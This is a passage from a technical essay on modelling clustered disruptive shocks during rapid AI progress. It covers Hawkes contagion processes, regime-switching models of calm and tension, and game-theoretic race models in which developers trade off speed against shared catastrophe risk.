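$$\lambda_k(t) = \mu_k + \sum_j \sum_{t_i^j < t} \frac{n_{jk}}{\tau_{jk}}\, e^{-(t - t_i^j)/\tau_{jk}}$$

where $t_i^j$ are the dates of past type $j$ shocks. Here is a small example:

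| One shock of this type triggers, on average | Sabotage | Export cut-offs | Market panics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Export cut-off | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Market panic | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, now replaces $n$. It is the factor by which each generation of shocks grows or shrinks once the mix of types has settled. As Laub and colleagues note, the process is stable only if the spectral radius is below 1. Here it is 0.55. Counting the initial shock, an act of sabotage starts a cluster of 2.7 shocks on average, and a panic starts one of 1.8.

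Tripling the two links between sabotage and export cut-offs to 0.9, so that each usually provokes the other, raises the spectral radius to 1.08 and makes the process unstable. This happens even though no type triggers more than 0.3 further shocks of its own kind. A modeller who studied sabotage, export controls and markets separately would see only the diagonal of the matrix and wrongly conclude that the process was stable.

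The drawback is the number of parameters, since the five types of shock from the first section need 25 entries instead of five branching ratios. Statisticians try to set most of the entries to zero, and for AI a modeller will have to choose which ones largely by argument. The zero in the table, for instance, rests on the assumption that a fall in share prices doesn't lead anyone to sabotage a data centre. Somebody could reasonably disagree, since a panic might leave a struggling developer with worse security.

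### Where AI progress enters

The simplest option is to let capability raise the baseline, by replacing $\mu$ with one of the hazard functions from the previous section. Better AI then makes initial shocks more frequent but doesn't affect how far they spread. Sadeler Perrin, Bonnet and colleagues (2025), in *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline*, study a process whose baseline depends on a continuously changing outside quantity. Their intended application is neurons, which fire in response to a stimulus as well as to earlier firing. Their long-run results assume that the outside quantity fluctuates within a stable range, which AI capability does not do in a takeoff, but the definition of the process still works for a rising path.

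Capability could instead raise the branching ratio $n$. This assumes that advanced AI makes crises harder to contain, perhaps because automated systems respond before diplomats can. Suppose $n$ is 0.3 today and rises by 0.1 with each OOM of effective compute. After 6 OOM, $n$ is 0.9 and the average cluster has grown from 1.4 shocks to 10, with no change in the baseline rate. An absence of shocks in the early years would be weak evidence against this, because the branching ratio has no effect until a first shock occurs.

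The memory time $\tau$ is the least obvious place for AI progress to enter the model. If AI speeds up retaliation, $\tau$ falls and, with the branching ratio $n$ fixed, the same number of shocks arrives sooner. Many papers write the kernel as $\alpha e^{-\beta t}$, where $n = \alpha/\beta$ and $\tau = 1/\beta$. In this form, doubling $\tau$ while holding $\alpha$ fixed also doubles $n$. In the worked example, that would raise $n$ from 0.5 to 1, the edge of instability, even if the modeller meant to change only the timing. It is safer to specify $n$ and $\tau$ separately.

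If the branching ratio depends on capability, the modeller must choose whether to use capability at the time of the earlier event or capability now. In *Hawkes Processes with Stochastic Excitations* (Lee, Lim and Ong, 2016), the strength of contagion varies randomly over time, but each event keeps the strength it had when it happened. In *Modelling Regime Shifts in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets with State-dependent Hawkes Processes* (2026), the current state of the market determines how much all past events affect the current event rate. For AI, the second approach would mean that an old grievance becomes more dangerous as the means of acting on it improve.

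This choice hardly matters when AI progress is slow. Suppose a shock happens when $n$ is 0.5, and $n$ rises by 0.1 per OOM. If contagion depends on the current state, the shock will have an average of 0.55 offspring at 1 OOM a year and 0.65 at 3 OOM a year, instead of 0.5. The current state is probably the better choice for sabotage, where new tools make existing enemies more capable. The state at the time of the shock seems better for a panic, because the size of the boom that just collapsed determines how many lenders are in trouble.

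Of the three options, raising the baseline is the easiest to defend and should probably come first. Letting the branching ratio rise has a much larger effect on the worst outcomes, but there is very little evidence about it. A rising baseline can produce clusters of shocks that look like contagion, so a model fitted with only one of the two effects will tend to overestimate that effect.

### A process that changes its own state

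In the versions above, AI progress affects shocks, but shocks don't affect AI progress. Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen (2018), in *State-dependent Hawkes processes and their application to limit order book modelling*, provide a model in which the influence runs both ways. It has a set of event types and a state $X$ that takes one of a few values. The rate of type $e$ events is

$$\lambda_e(t) = \nu_e + \sum_{e'} \sum_{t_i^{e'} < t} k_{e'e}\left(t - t_i^{e'},\, X(t_i^{e'})\right)$$

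where $\nu_e$ is the baseline and the kernel $k_{e'e}$ depends on the state just after the earlier event. When an event happens, the state may also change, with probabilities that depend on the type of event and the previous state. Between events, the state stays put.

For AI, the state could be "leader far ahead" or "rivals close together". Successful sabotage in the first state might have a 60% chance of moving the world to the second, where shocks might trigger fewer further shocks because nobody feels desperate.

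The coupling doesn't make the model hard to fit, because the log-likelihood splits into one part that contains only the transition probabilities and another that contains only the parameters of the event rates. The estimate of how often sabotage closes the gap is the share of sabotage acts that closed it, among those that happened while the leader was far ahead. Fitting the rates is then about as hard as fitting an ordinary Hawkes process with several event types.

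Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen applied the model to a year of trading in Intel shares on Nasdaq. Their events were orders that tend to push the price up or down. In one version of the model, the state was the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which is usually one cent, the minimum. When the gap widened to two cents or more, the tendency of orders to trigger further orders of the same kind doubled. The spectral radius was then consistently above 1, and an ordinary Hawkes process with those values would produce events at an ever-increasing rate.

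The market stayed stable, presumably because the wide gap seldom lasted. An order was more likely to return the gap to one cent than to widen it. The most useful lesson for AI modellers is that a state can be unstable by itself without making the whole process unstable, provided that the shocks it produces tend to end it. But if shocks during a crisis tend to prolong the crisis, a spectral radius above 1 in that state is dangerous. We can't tell from share trading which case applies to AI. The trading data set also has at least 50,000 orders a day, while a history of AI shocks might contain only ten events.

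### When the state moves continuously

AI capability doesn't wait for a shock before it changes, so the list of states and transition probabilities has to go. A growth law for the time between shocks and a setback at each shock can replace it. With an exponential kernel, write $E$ for the extra risk left over from all past shocks. The rate is $\lambda = \mu(x) + E$, and

$$\text{between shocks:} \quad \frac{dx}{dt} = g(x), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -\frac{E}{\tau}$$

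$$\text{at a shock:} \quad x \to x - \Delta, \qquad E \to E + \frac{n(x)}{\tau}$$

where $\Delta$ is the setback in OOM. In this version, capability at the time of the shock determines its contagion. The pair $(x, E)$ contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

In the usual Hawkes process the rate can only fall between events, and the standard simulation method uses this to find an upper limit for the rate. Here the baseline may climb faster than the extra risk fades, so the modeller has to supply an upper limit. Sadeler Perrin and colleagues assume a bounded baseline for this reason. The modeller also can no longer estimate how shocks change the state by counting transitions. The likelihood still splits into separate factors if capability is observable and its growth law shares no parameters with the shock rate, but the modeller has to estimate the growth law and the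 setbacks directly.

In the coupled model, a shock can raise the risk of another shock at first and lower it later. Suppose capability grows at 1 OOM a year, the baseline rate is currently 0.2 shocks a year, and each OOM multiplies it by 2.2. A shock sets AI back by 1 OOM and has a branching ratio of 0.5 and a memory time of six months. The baseline falls to 0.09, but self-excitation initially adds 1 shock a year, which brings the total rate to 1.09. If no further shock follows, the rate stays higher than it would have been without the shock for about nine months, then is lower for as long as the setback lasts.

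### Shocks that lower later risk

The setback lowers risk by acting on capability. A plain linear Hawkes process can't produce this effect, because every past shock adds to the rate. Making the kernel negative doesn't solve the problem, because a rate can't be below zero. With a baseline of 0.1 a year, a shock that subtracted 0.5 would leave a rate of −0.4.

Yet a shock can plausibly reduce later risk. An attacker may use up its means of attack, security may tighten, or a crisis may release tension that had been building for years. A renewal Hawkes process can represent this built-up tension. *Renewal Hawkes Processes* (Cui, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) develops the model for systems with cascading failures. In the original version, the baseline rate depends on the time since the last immigrant (a shock from outside the system), and each new immigrant resets that time to zero.

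*SIR-Hawkes* (2017) handles exhaustion by multiplying the event rate by the share of a finite population that remains, as in epidemic models, where an infection slows as it runs out of people to infect. Suppose a rival has hidden five pieces of malicious code in the leader's data centres and can use each once. After two attacks, the rate is 60% of what it would otherwise have been, and after five it is zero. A branching ratio of 1.5 effectively falls to 0.9 after the second attack, which is below 1, so the attacks begin to die out. The model doesn't allow for the stock refilling, which is a weakness for AI because a rival with better AI could find new ways in faster than it uses the old ones.

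A more general method allows negative kernels and sets the rate to zero whenever the sum would be negative. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) notes that such nonlinear versions lose most of the convenient mathematics. The simple formulas for cluster size and long-run rate no longer hold. *Limit theorems for Hawkes processes including inhibition* (2021) shows that the process never has more events than a suitably matched linear one that keeps only the positive part of the kernel. A modeller who isn't sure how much shocks suppress one another can therefore ignore the suppression and get a cautious upper limit on the number of events.

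Costa and Ligonnière (2026), in *A branching construction for nonlinear Hawkes processes*, recover the family tree by starting with the tree of a linear process and pruning it as it grows. They keep each new shock with a probability that depends on the history so far, and removing a shock also removes all its descendants. The resulting rate is the linear rate multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which covers both the exhaustion model and the version with a floor at zero.

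They apply this to a pause after each event, during which no other event can happen. If the pause starts immediately, the number of events grows only linearly with time, however large the branching ratio is. With a six-month pause and a baseline of 0.1 a year, the long-run rate must lie between 0.095 and 2 a year. If the pause starts late, growth can be exponential, because several shocks may slip through before it begins. In the simplest case, where the extra risk from each shock never fades, the number of shocks grows exponentially at the rate

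$$\frac{a\delta}{2\delta + \varepsilon}$$

where $a$ is the extra risk per shock, $\delta$ is the delay and $\varepsilon$ is the length of the pause, which must be at least as long as the delay. With an extra risk of 1 a year, a one-month delay and a six-month pause, the growth rate is 0.125 a year. When the extra risk fades fast enough, a sufficiently short delay still gives linear growth. No real lockdown prevents every kind of shock, but the result suggests that how quickly developers lock down after an attack could matter as much as how long they stay locked down.

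Another way to keep the rate positive is to put the whole sum inside an exponential, so that each shock multiplies the rate instead of adding to it. This handles suppression well, since a shock can multiply the rate by a number below 1, such as 0.5. But when shocks raise the rate, it can grow explosively. If each shock triples the rate and ten arrive in quick succession, the rate becomes about 59,000 times higher, and the next shocks come even faster. This version can produce infinitely many shocks in a finite time, which the linear process can't do even with a branching ratio above 1. A contagion model that uses it therefore needs a cap on the rate.

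## Switching between calm and crisis: regime-switching models

In a Hawkes process, the hazard rises above its baseline only after a shock, then fades unless another shock follows. But two countries can stay close to conflict for years without either attacking, and the risk of an attack is higher throughout that time. Regime-switching models represent this by assuming a few lasting conditions, or regimes, each with its own hazard rate, and random jumps between them.

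### Hamilton's model of recessions

The standard regime-switching model comes from economics. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modelled US output as switching between regimes of growth and decline. The switches follow a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends on the current regime but not on how long it has lasted. Nobody observes the regime directly, so an algorithm infers it from the output figures.

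In *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, Hamilton (2016) suspects that different forces take over in a recession, such as falling demand and rising unemployment that feed on each other. He also takes seriously the view that a recession is only a run of bad luck. A cluster of AI incidents could likewise be bad luck at a constant rate or a sign that relations between rivals have changed.

A transition matrix lists the chances of staying in each regime or moving to each of the others in one period. In the US record, an expansion quarter is followed by another 95% of the time, so an expansion lasts 20 quarters on average. When Hamilton ignored the official recession dates and fitted the model to output alone, he got very similar values.

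Shocks can come on any day, so a takeoff model needs the continuous-time form. This replaces the probabilities with switching rates, collected in a generator matrix $Q$. With a calm and a tense regime, an entry rate into tension of $a$ and a return rate of $r$,

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} -a & a \\ r & -r \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P(t) = e^{Qt}$$

where $P(t)$ is the transition matrix for a period of length $t$. With illustrative rates of $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$ a year, a calm world has a 7.5% chance of being tense a year later, and a tense world has a 62% chance.

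### Letting AI progress drive the switches

In Hamilton's original model, the transition probabilities are constant. Diebold, Lee and Weinbach's *Regime switching with time-varying transition probabilities* (1993) let them depend on observed variables. Filardo's *Business-Cycle Phases and Their Transitional Dynamics* (1994) did the same for the business cycle, and the phases he inferred from monthly output closely matched the traditional dates.

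The usual formula for the probability of staying in a regime is $1/(1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z)})$, where $z$ is an observed variable, such as a leading indicator. Each regime has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a variable can affect entry into a crisis without affecting recovery from it. In continuous time, the simplest equivalent is a switching rate of $e^{\alpha + \beta z}$, which is always positive.

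Modeling AI rivalry seems to require at least three regimes. The compute growth figure for the calm regime below is the one METR assumes until 2029, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Regime | Shocks per year | Leader's compute growth per year | Possible next regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.02 | 2.6-fold | Tense |
| Tense | 0.4 | 3-fold | Calm or open conflict |
| Open conflict | 3 | 0.8-fold | Tense |

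In this model, compute grows faster under tension because governments fund a race. For a rival cut off from advanced chips, growth under tension could easily fall below the calm figure of 2.6, so a model that tracks the lead needs separate growth figures for the two sides. A leader that spends two of five years in open conflict and the other three in calm ends up with about a tenth of the compute it would have had after five calm years, even if no shock hits. The growth figure of 0.8 for open conflict must leave out the damage from individual strikes, or the model will count that damage twice.

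The variables from the hazard functions can now drive the switches instead of the shocks themselves:

- Calm to tense: capability level, or growth rate if what alarms governments is surprise.
- Tense to open conflict: perceived lead, because an attack is a deliberate choice.
- Tense to calm: growth rate, with a negative sign. Negotiators need time, and each new generation of models can make the terms out of date.
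- Open conflict to tense: probably none of them. Exhaustion and mediation end wars, and a constant rate is good enough.

The table also rules out a direct jump from calm to open conflict, which is debatable because an attacker who wants surprise will try to keep things looking calm.

Hamilton warns that there are usually too few data to estimate a model in which every parameter varies, and for recessions he recommends constant switching rates. A model meant to show how AI progress affects disruption can't follow that advice fully, but it can start with a single slope for the effect of AI progress on the rate of entry into tension, then add the effect of perceived lead on attacks.

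### A worked case with two regimes

With open conflict left out for now, the model has two states, calm and tension. Shocks come at a rate of 0.02 a year in calm and 0.4 a year under tension. Tension ends at a rate of 0.5 a year, so it lasts two years on average. The rate of entering tension starts at 0.1 a year and doubles with each order of magnitude (OOM), so after $x$ OOMs it is $a(x) = 0.1 \times 2^x$.

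If capability stayed at $x$ for a long time, the world would be tense for a share $a/(a+r)$ of the time, and the average hazard would be

$$\bar\lambda(x) = 0.02 + 0.38 \times \frac{a(x)}{a(x) + 0.5}$$

This formula also works for a growing $x$ if regimes switch quickly compared with AI progress. The last two columns don't rely on that assumption. They show results from tracking the share of tense worlds as capability rises, starting from the long-run share of 17%.

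| OOM gained | Long-run share of time tense | Average hazard, fast switching | Average hazard at 1 OOM a year | Average hazard at 3 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 62% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

With fast switching, the average hazard triples over 3 OOM because the world spends more of its time in the dangerous regime. The hazard within each regime doesn't change, so a modeller who looked only at the shock rate within each regime would conclude that AI progress has no effect on risk.

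At these switching rates, however, the share of tense worlds takes nine to twenty months to adjust, so at 3 OOM a year politics lags far behind the technology and the hazard on arrival is 0.14 instead of 0.25. If AI progress then stopped, the average hazard would keep climbing, to 0.22 a year later. Hazard functions that depend only on the current level or growth rate can't produce this delayed rise. In a model of a pause, the first year would therefore look like a failure even if the pause had no harmful effect.

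Using the average hazard also overstates the chance of at least one shock. If capability stays at its starting level for ten years, putting the average of 0.083 into the survival formula gives a 57% chance, but the correct figure is 47%. The chance is lower because shocks cluster, as they do with contagion, which leaves more decades without any. The modeller therefore has to average survival probabilities over the regime paths instead of averaging the hazard.

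### Regimes compared with contagion

Hawkes and regime-switching models both produce clusters of shocks, but they differ in how the risk changes between shocks. In a Hawkes process with a memory time of six months, 86% of the extra risk fades within a year if there is no new shock. In the two-regime model, the rate stays at 0.4 for as long as the tension lasts, and the tension has a 61% chance of lasting at least another year. Tension can also start without any shock, so unlike contagion, it can raise the chance of the first one.

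Preventing one shock achieves more if shocks trigger one another than if a tense regime produces them all. In the first case, stopping an act of sabotage also stops the retaliation, the export ban and the panic that would have followed. In the second, the other shocks keep occurring at the same rate, and only a change in relations lowers it. Regime changes can look like self-excitation in a record of events, so the record alone may not show which policy would work.

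Export controls fit the regime model well because a ban stays in force without any new event and slows the target's compute growth until someone repeals it. The exchange of bans and counter-bans in the first few months is closer to contagion. Mobilisation, in which a state directs its companies, chips and electricity to a national AI project, is the clearest case for a regime, since budgets and new agencies last longer than the scare that created them.

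Models of market stress need both self-excitation and regime switching. Panic selling triggers more selling and dies down within days or weeks, which an exponential kernel describes. A funding shortage can last for years, which calls for a separate regime. Hamilton's survey covers a model by Brunnermeier and Sannikov in which a series of losses forces the most productive investors to sell, after which the economy can stay in a bad state for a long time.

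Covert sabotage also has to be modeled in two parts, the attacks and any contagion from them. A regime suits the attacks because a campaign is either under way or not, though the victim may not know which. Victims don't retaliate for sabotage they haven't noticed, so any contagion should start on the day of discovery, not the day of the damage.

### Hybrids

A Markov-modulated Hawkes process combines the two mechanisms. *Intermittency induced by long memory under stochastic regime switching* (2026) gives a general form, which for one type of shock and an exponential kernel becomes

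$$\lambda(t) = \mu_Z + \sum_{t_i < t} \frac{n_Z}{\tau_Z}\, e^{-(t - t_i)/\tau_Z}$$

where $Z$ is the current regime, with its own baseline, branching ratio and memory time. The regime changes by itself, whereas in the state-dependent process of Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen only events can change it.

*Markov-Modulated Hawkes Processes for Sporadic and Bursty Event Occurrences* (Wu, Ward and colleagues, 2019) shows why a model might need both regime switching and self-excitation. It examines emails from one university user to another over a semester, which came in bursts separated by long silences and occasional isolated messages. A plain Hawkes process handles the silences and isolated messages badly, because every event makes another one more likely. A model that switched between two constant rates failed to pick out the different patterns of activity. The paper's hybrid model has a quiet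 state, in which emails arrive independently, and an active state, in which they trigger one another. It described the emails better than earlier models did.

In the AI analogy, a hacked data centre leads to an investigation in calm times and to retaliation in a crisis. Suppose the branching ratio $n$ is 0.1 in calm and 1.2 in a crisis, with a memory time $\tau$ of six months. Shocks then grow at a rate of $(n-1)/\tau = 0.4$ a year during the crisis. If the crisis ends at a rate of 0.5 a year, the average number of shocks in it is finite. With a branching ratio of 1.3, the growth rate is 0.6, which exceeds the rate at which crises end, and the average is infinite because a few very long crises dominate it. A modeller who allows a branching ratio above 1 in a crisis therefore also has to check how long the crisis can last.

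### Inferring a regime nobody can see

Governments don't announce that they have moved from calm to tense, so the modeller has to estimate the probability $\pi$ that the present regime is the tense one. The procedure is called filtering, and it applies Bayes's rule over and over. Write $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_T$ for the calm and tense shock rates. Then

$$\text{between shocks:} \quad \frac{d\pi}{dt} = a(1-\pi) - r\pi - (\lambda_T - \lambda_C)\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

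$$\text{at a shock:} \quad \pi \to \frac{\lambda_T\, \pi}{\lambda_T\, \pi + \lambda_C (1-\pi)}$$

The first two terms allow for unobserved switches, and the third lowers $\pi$ for each day without a shock. In the two-regime example at the starting level of capability, $\pi$ begins at 17%. A single shock raises it to 80%. A long quiet period lowers it only to about 11%, since even a tense year usually passes without a shock. An observer who sees only shocks would therefore detect a crisis late and could hardly confirm calm. A real application would need other evidence, such as troop movements, export licence refusals or official statements.

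Filters can do much better when there are many events. *Filters and smoothers for self-exciting Markov modulated counting processes* (2013) tests one on simulated data with two regimes that both average 20 events per unit of time over the long run. Events come in bursts in one regime and steadily in the other, so the filter can tell the regimes apart only by the pattern of events. A handful of AI shocks would show very little of such a pattern.

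A regime can also be partly visible. In the football data used in *Modeling Event Dynamics by Self-Exciting Processes with Random Memory*, the "hot" state begins with a corner kick, so the analyst knows when it starts but not when it ends. A crisis that starts with a strike on a data centre would be similar.

Filardo (1998), in *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities*, shows that the standard fitting method generally requires the variable driving the switches to be uncorrelated with the hidden regime, given the other observed data. Capability doesn't meet this requirement if conflict slows compute growth. Using last year's capability doesn't always help, because the regime may have changed well before any shock revealed it. The modeller then has to fit capability growth and the regimes together. This is a problem only for estimation, since in a simulation the modeller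 chooses how both capability and the regimes evolve.

An indicator can also lose its predictive power. Psaradakis and Sola (2017), in *Markov-Switching Models with State-Dependent Time-Varying Transition Probabilities*, cite a study in which US money growth helped to predict recessions until the official definition of money changed. When the later years were included, the effect vanished and the inferred regimes no longer matched the official recession dates. In their own simulations, ignoring such breaks gave badly biased estimates even with 6,400 observations. The link between AI capability and tension could break in the same way once governments start treating AI as a military matter, or when researchers change how they measure effective compute.

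### A regime that has never occurred

A regime's parameters can only be estimated from observations made within it. Hamilton counts 11 US recessions since the Second World War, with about 50 quarters of data between them, and thinks this is enough to estimate one or two parameters fairly well. Open conflict over AI has not occurred, so there are no data from which to estimate the parameters of that regime.

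Time spent in tension provides a little evidence about how often conflict starts. Five tense years without a war make an entry rate above 0.6 a year unlikely, at the usual 5% level. But they provide no evidence about how many shocks a conflict would bring, how much it would slow compute growth or how long it would last. The results depend heavily on all three. With the figures in the three-regime table, each year of conflict leaves the leader with half an OOM less compute than a year of calm would. A one-year war is a modest delay, while a four-year war reduces compute by 2 OOM relative to calm and brings 12 shocks on average. If the modeller supplies priors for these three parameters, a fitting program will still report estimates, but they will only reproduce the priors.

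Economists who forecast with regimes that never repeat offer a partial remedy. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, whose method Hamilton describes, use the size and duration of past breaks to predict what future ones will be like. An AI modeller could reasonably draw the length of a conflict from past wars between major powers in the same way. But there is no comparable figure from past wars for the effect on AI compute, so the modeller should run the simulation over a wide range of values for that effect and report how much the results change.

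## Letting developers respond to the hazard they create: race models with a shared disaster

In the models so far, a developer follows the path the takeoff model gives it until a shock hits, however dangerous that path becomes. Real developers watch the danger too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival firms backed him. A simulation on a fixed path overstates the chance of a shock if developers slow down as the hazard rises, and understates it if fear of a rival makes them speed up.

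Economists study this choice with race models. In these models, the shock is usually a disaster that permanently ends every developer's profits, whoever caused it.

### A race in which each team chooses once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability one minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

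With a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, so does giving teams more information about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an added reason to cut corners on safety.

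*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, so it works like lower enmity. If the winner gives away half its profits and the teams regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. The risk for two fully informed teams then falls from 67% to 49% with no change in the technology.

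The model has no time in it, however. Each team chooses once, so nobody can slow down and see whether a rival follows.

### Two firms that can change pace

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability $A$ is its accumulated speed. Safety, which could mean alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1 (not to be confused with the growth rate of capability). The hazard rate is zero until the more capable firm passes the safety level, then rises with the gap between them. If the firms pause above that level, existing systems remain dangerous, but the hazard falls as safety catches up.

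Until a disaster occurs, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$. Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the firm's own capability raises its profits, and $\beta$, which is smaller than $\alpha$, is how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. Both firms discount the future at rate $r$.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed $g$, they face no risk and their profits grow at $g(\alpha - \beta)$. If both race, their profits grow at $\alpha - \beta$ but the hazard climbs. Per unit of current profit, pacing and racing forever are worth

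$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)}, \qquad R = \int_0^\infty e^{-(r - \alpha + \beta)t - \Lambda(t)}\,dt = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha - \beta) + \lambda_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\Lambda(t)$ is the cumulative hazard on the racing path. The last expression defines the effective hazard $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$: the constant hazard rate that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is with the true, changing one.

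The first cutoff for $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ is $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the extra profit growth from joint racing. Below this cutoff, racing together is worth more than pacing together ($R > P$). Permanent pacing is then impossible, because either firm can break away and guarantee itself at least $R$.

The second cutoff comes from the case where the leader is at the threshold and its rival always races. If the leader slows to speed $g$, it avoids all risk until the rival catches up, but gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of profit growth. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so the cutoff doesn't depend on $\beta$. The leader is better off slowing down if $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$.

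| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only |

In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and firms that are level keep pace with safety. Level firms pause until safety arrives if they are slightly above the threshold, but they still race if they are far above it, because they would lose too much by waiting.

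Fudenberg and Koh's example has $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 1/2$, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rate rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above safety, a slope they chose to give an effective hazard of 0.9. Both outcomes are possible because 0.9 lies between the cutoffs.

Take a leader at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. Racing on is worth $1/(3 - 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448$ per unit of its current profit. If it slows to the speed of safety instead, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If both firms race from then on, the slowdown is worth

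$$\frac{1 - e^{-0.6}}{3} + e^{-0.6} \times 0.3448 = 0.3396$$

which is slightly less than racing on. But if both firms pace after drawing level, 0.4 replaces 0.3448 in this formula, and the slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader's first move is the same in both cases. Whether it pays depends on what the leader expects the rival to do after catching up.

The difference in risk is much larger than the difference in profit. Under the same hazard function, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 80% if both firms race from the threshold and zero if both pace.

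A more dangerous technology can also lead developers to take a safer path. With the example's other numbers fixed, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard slope is below about 2.9, and it stops being an equilibrium above about 7.5. Raising the hazard can therefore reduce the number of disasters in a simulation where developers respond to it, but not in one where their path is fixed. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed.

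The existence of the middle region is more useful to a modeller than the numbers, which Fudenberg and Koh did not calibrate. To keep payoffs finite, they also require the discount rate to exceed the growth rate of profits under joint racing. If AI profits doubled every year, the discount rate would have to be above 69% a year.

### Hidden capability and agreements that expire

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately, but AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag $L$ between development and deployment. Profits and risk depend only on deployed models, and the rival sees only those. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the rival reacts.

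Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag. Between them, if the hazard rate itself never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. For the same profit parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of 0.61 units of time. By then, a cheat would have a lead of 0.30, which permanently raises its profits by 36% compared with a race that starts level. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag if it had access to internal models.

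This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous. But their teams choose once, so learning a rival's capability only shows them how close the race is. In a continuing race, it also lets a firm respond by racing when a rival breaks away, and the threat of that response makes restraint possible.

Pacing can also become unsustainable over time. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, growing compute makes a secret breakout quicker each month. Deterring it therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from the agreement. In an illustrative calibration, cooperation can be sustained for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout. A simulation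 that includes a pause should therefore not assume it will last until the danger has passed.

### A shared disaster that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. The first deployment costs $I$ and ends the game. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and worth $V$, and otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them $K$. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

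$$\text{leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)K - I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)K$$

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better than following whenever $V$ is above $I/\pi$, however large $K$ is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if $V$ is above $(I + (1-\pi)K)/\pi$. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because a state there deploys first even though the expected value of deploying is negative.

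For example, let $\pi = 0.8$, $I = 1$ and $K = 100$. A state deploys once AGI is worth 1.25, although deployment is worthwhile only above 26.25. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad ($K = 1000$), the second threshold rises to about 251 while the first stays at 1.25.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's 75%, deploying first reduces its expected loss by $0.05 \times 100 = 5$, which is more than the cost of deployment. Tan therefore expects that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little by itself to slow the race and might accelerate it.

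The cancellation depends on comparing deployment with only one alternative, in which an equally careless rival deploys instead. The possibility that nobody deploys yet is missing. Suppose a state that holds back expects its rival to deploy with probability $q$, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. The threshold for deploying first is then

$$V > \frac{I + (1-q)(1-\pi)K}{\pi}$$

This is 1.25 with $q = 1$, as in Tan, 3.75 with $q = 0.9$, and 13.75 with $q = 0.5$. The size of the catastrophe matters if the rival might also hold back. Tan defends setting $q = 1$ by saying that the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is the default. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that Tan discusses, acceleration is instead a choice, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

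### Why the models disagree

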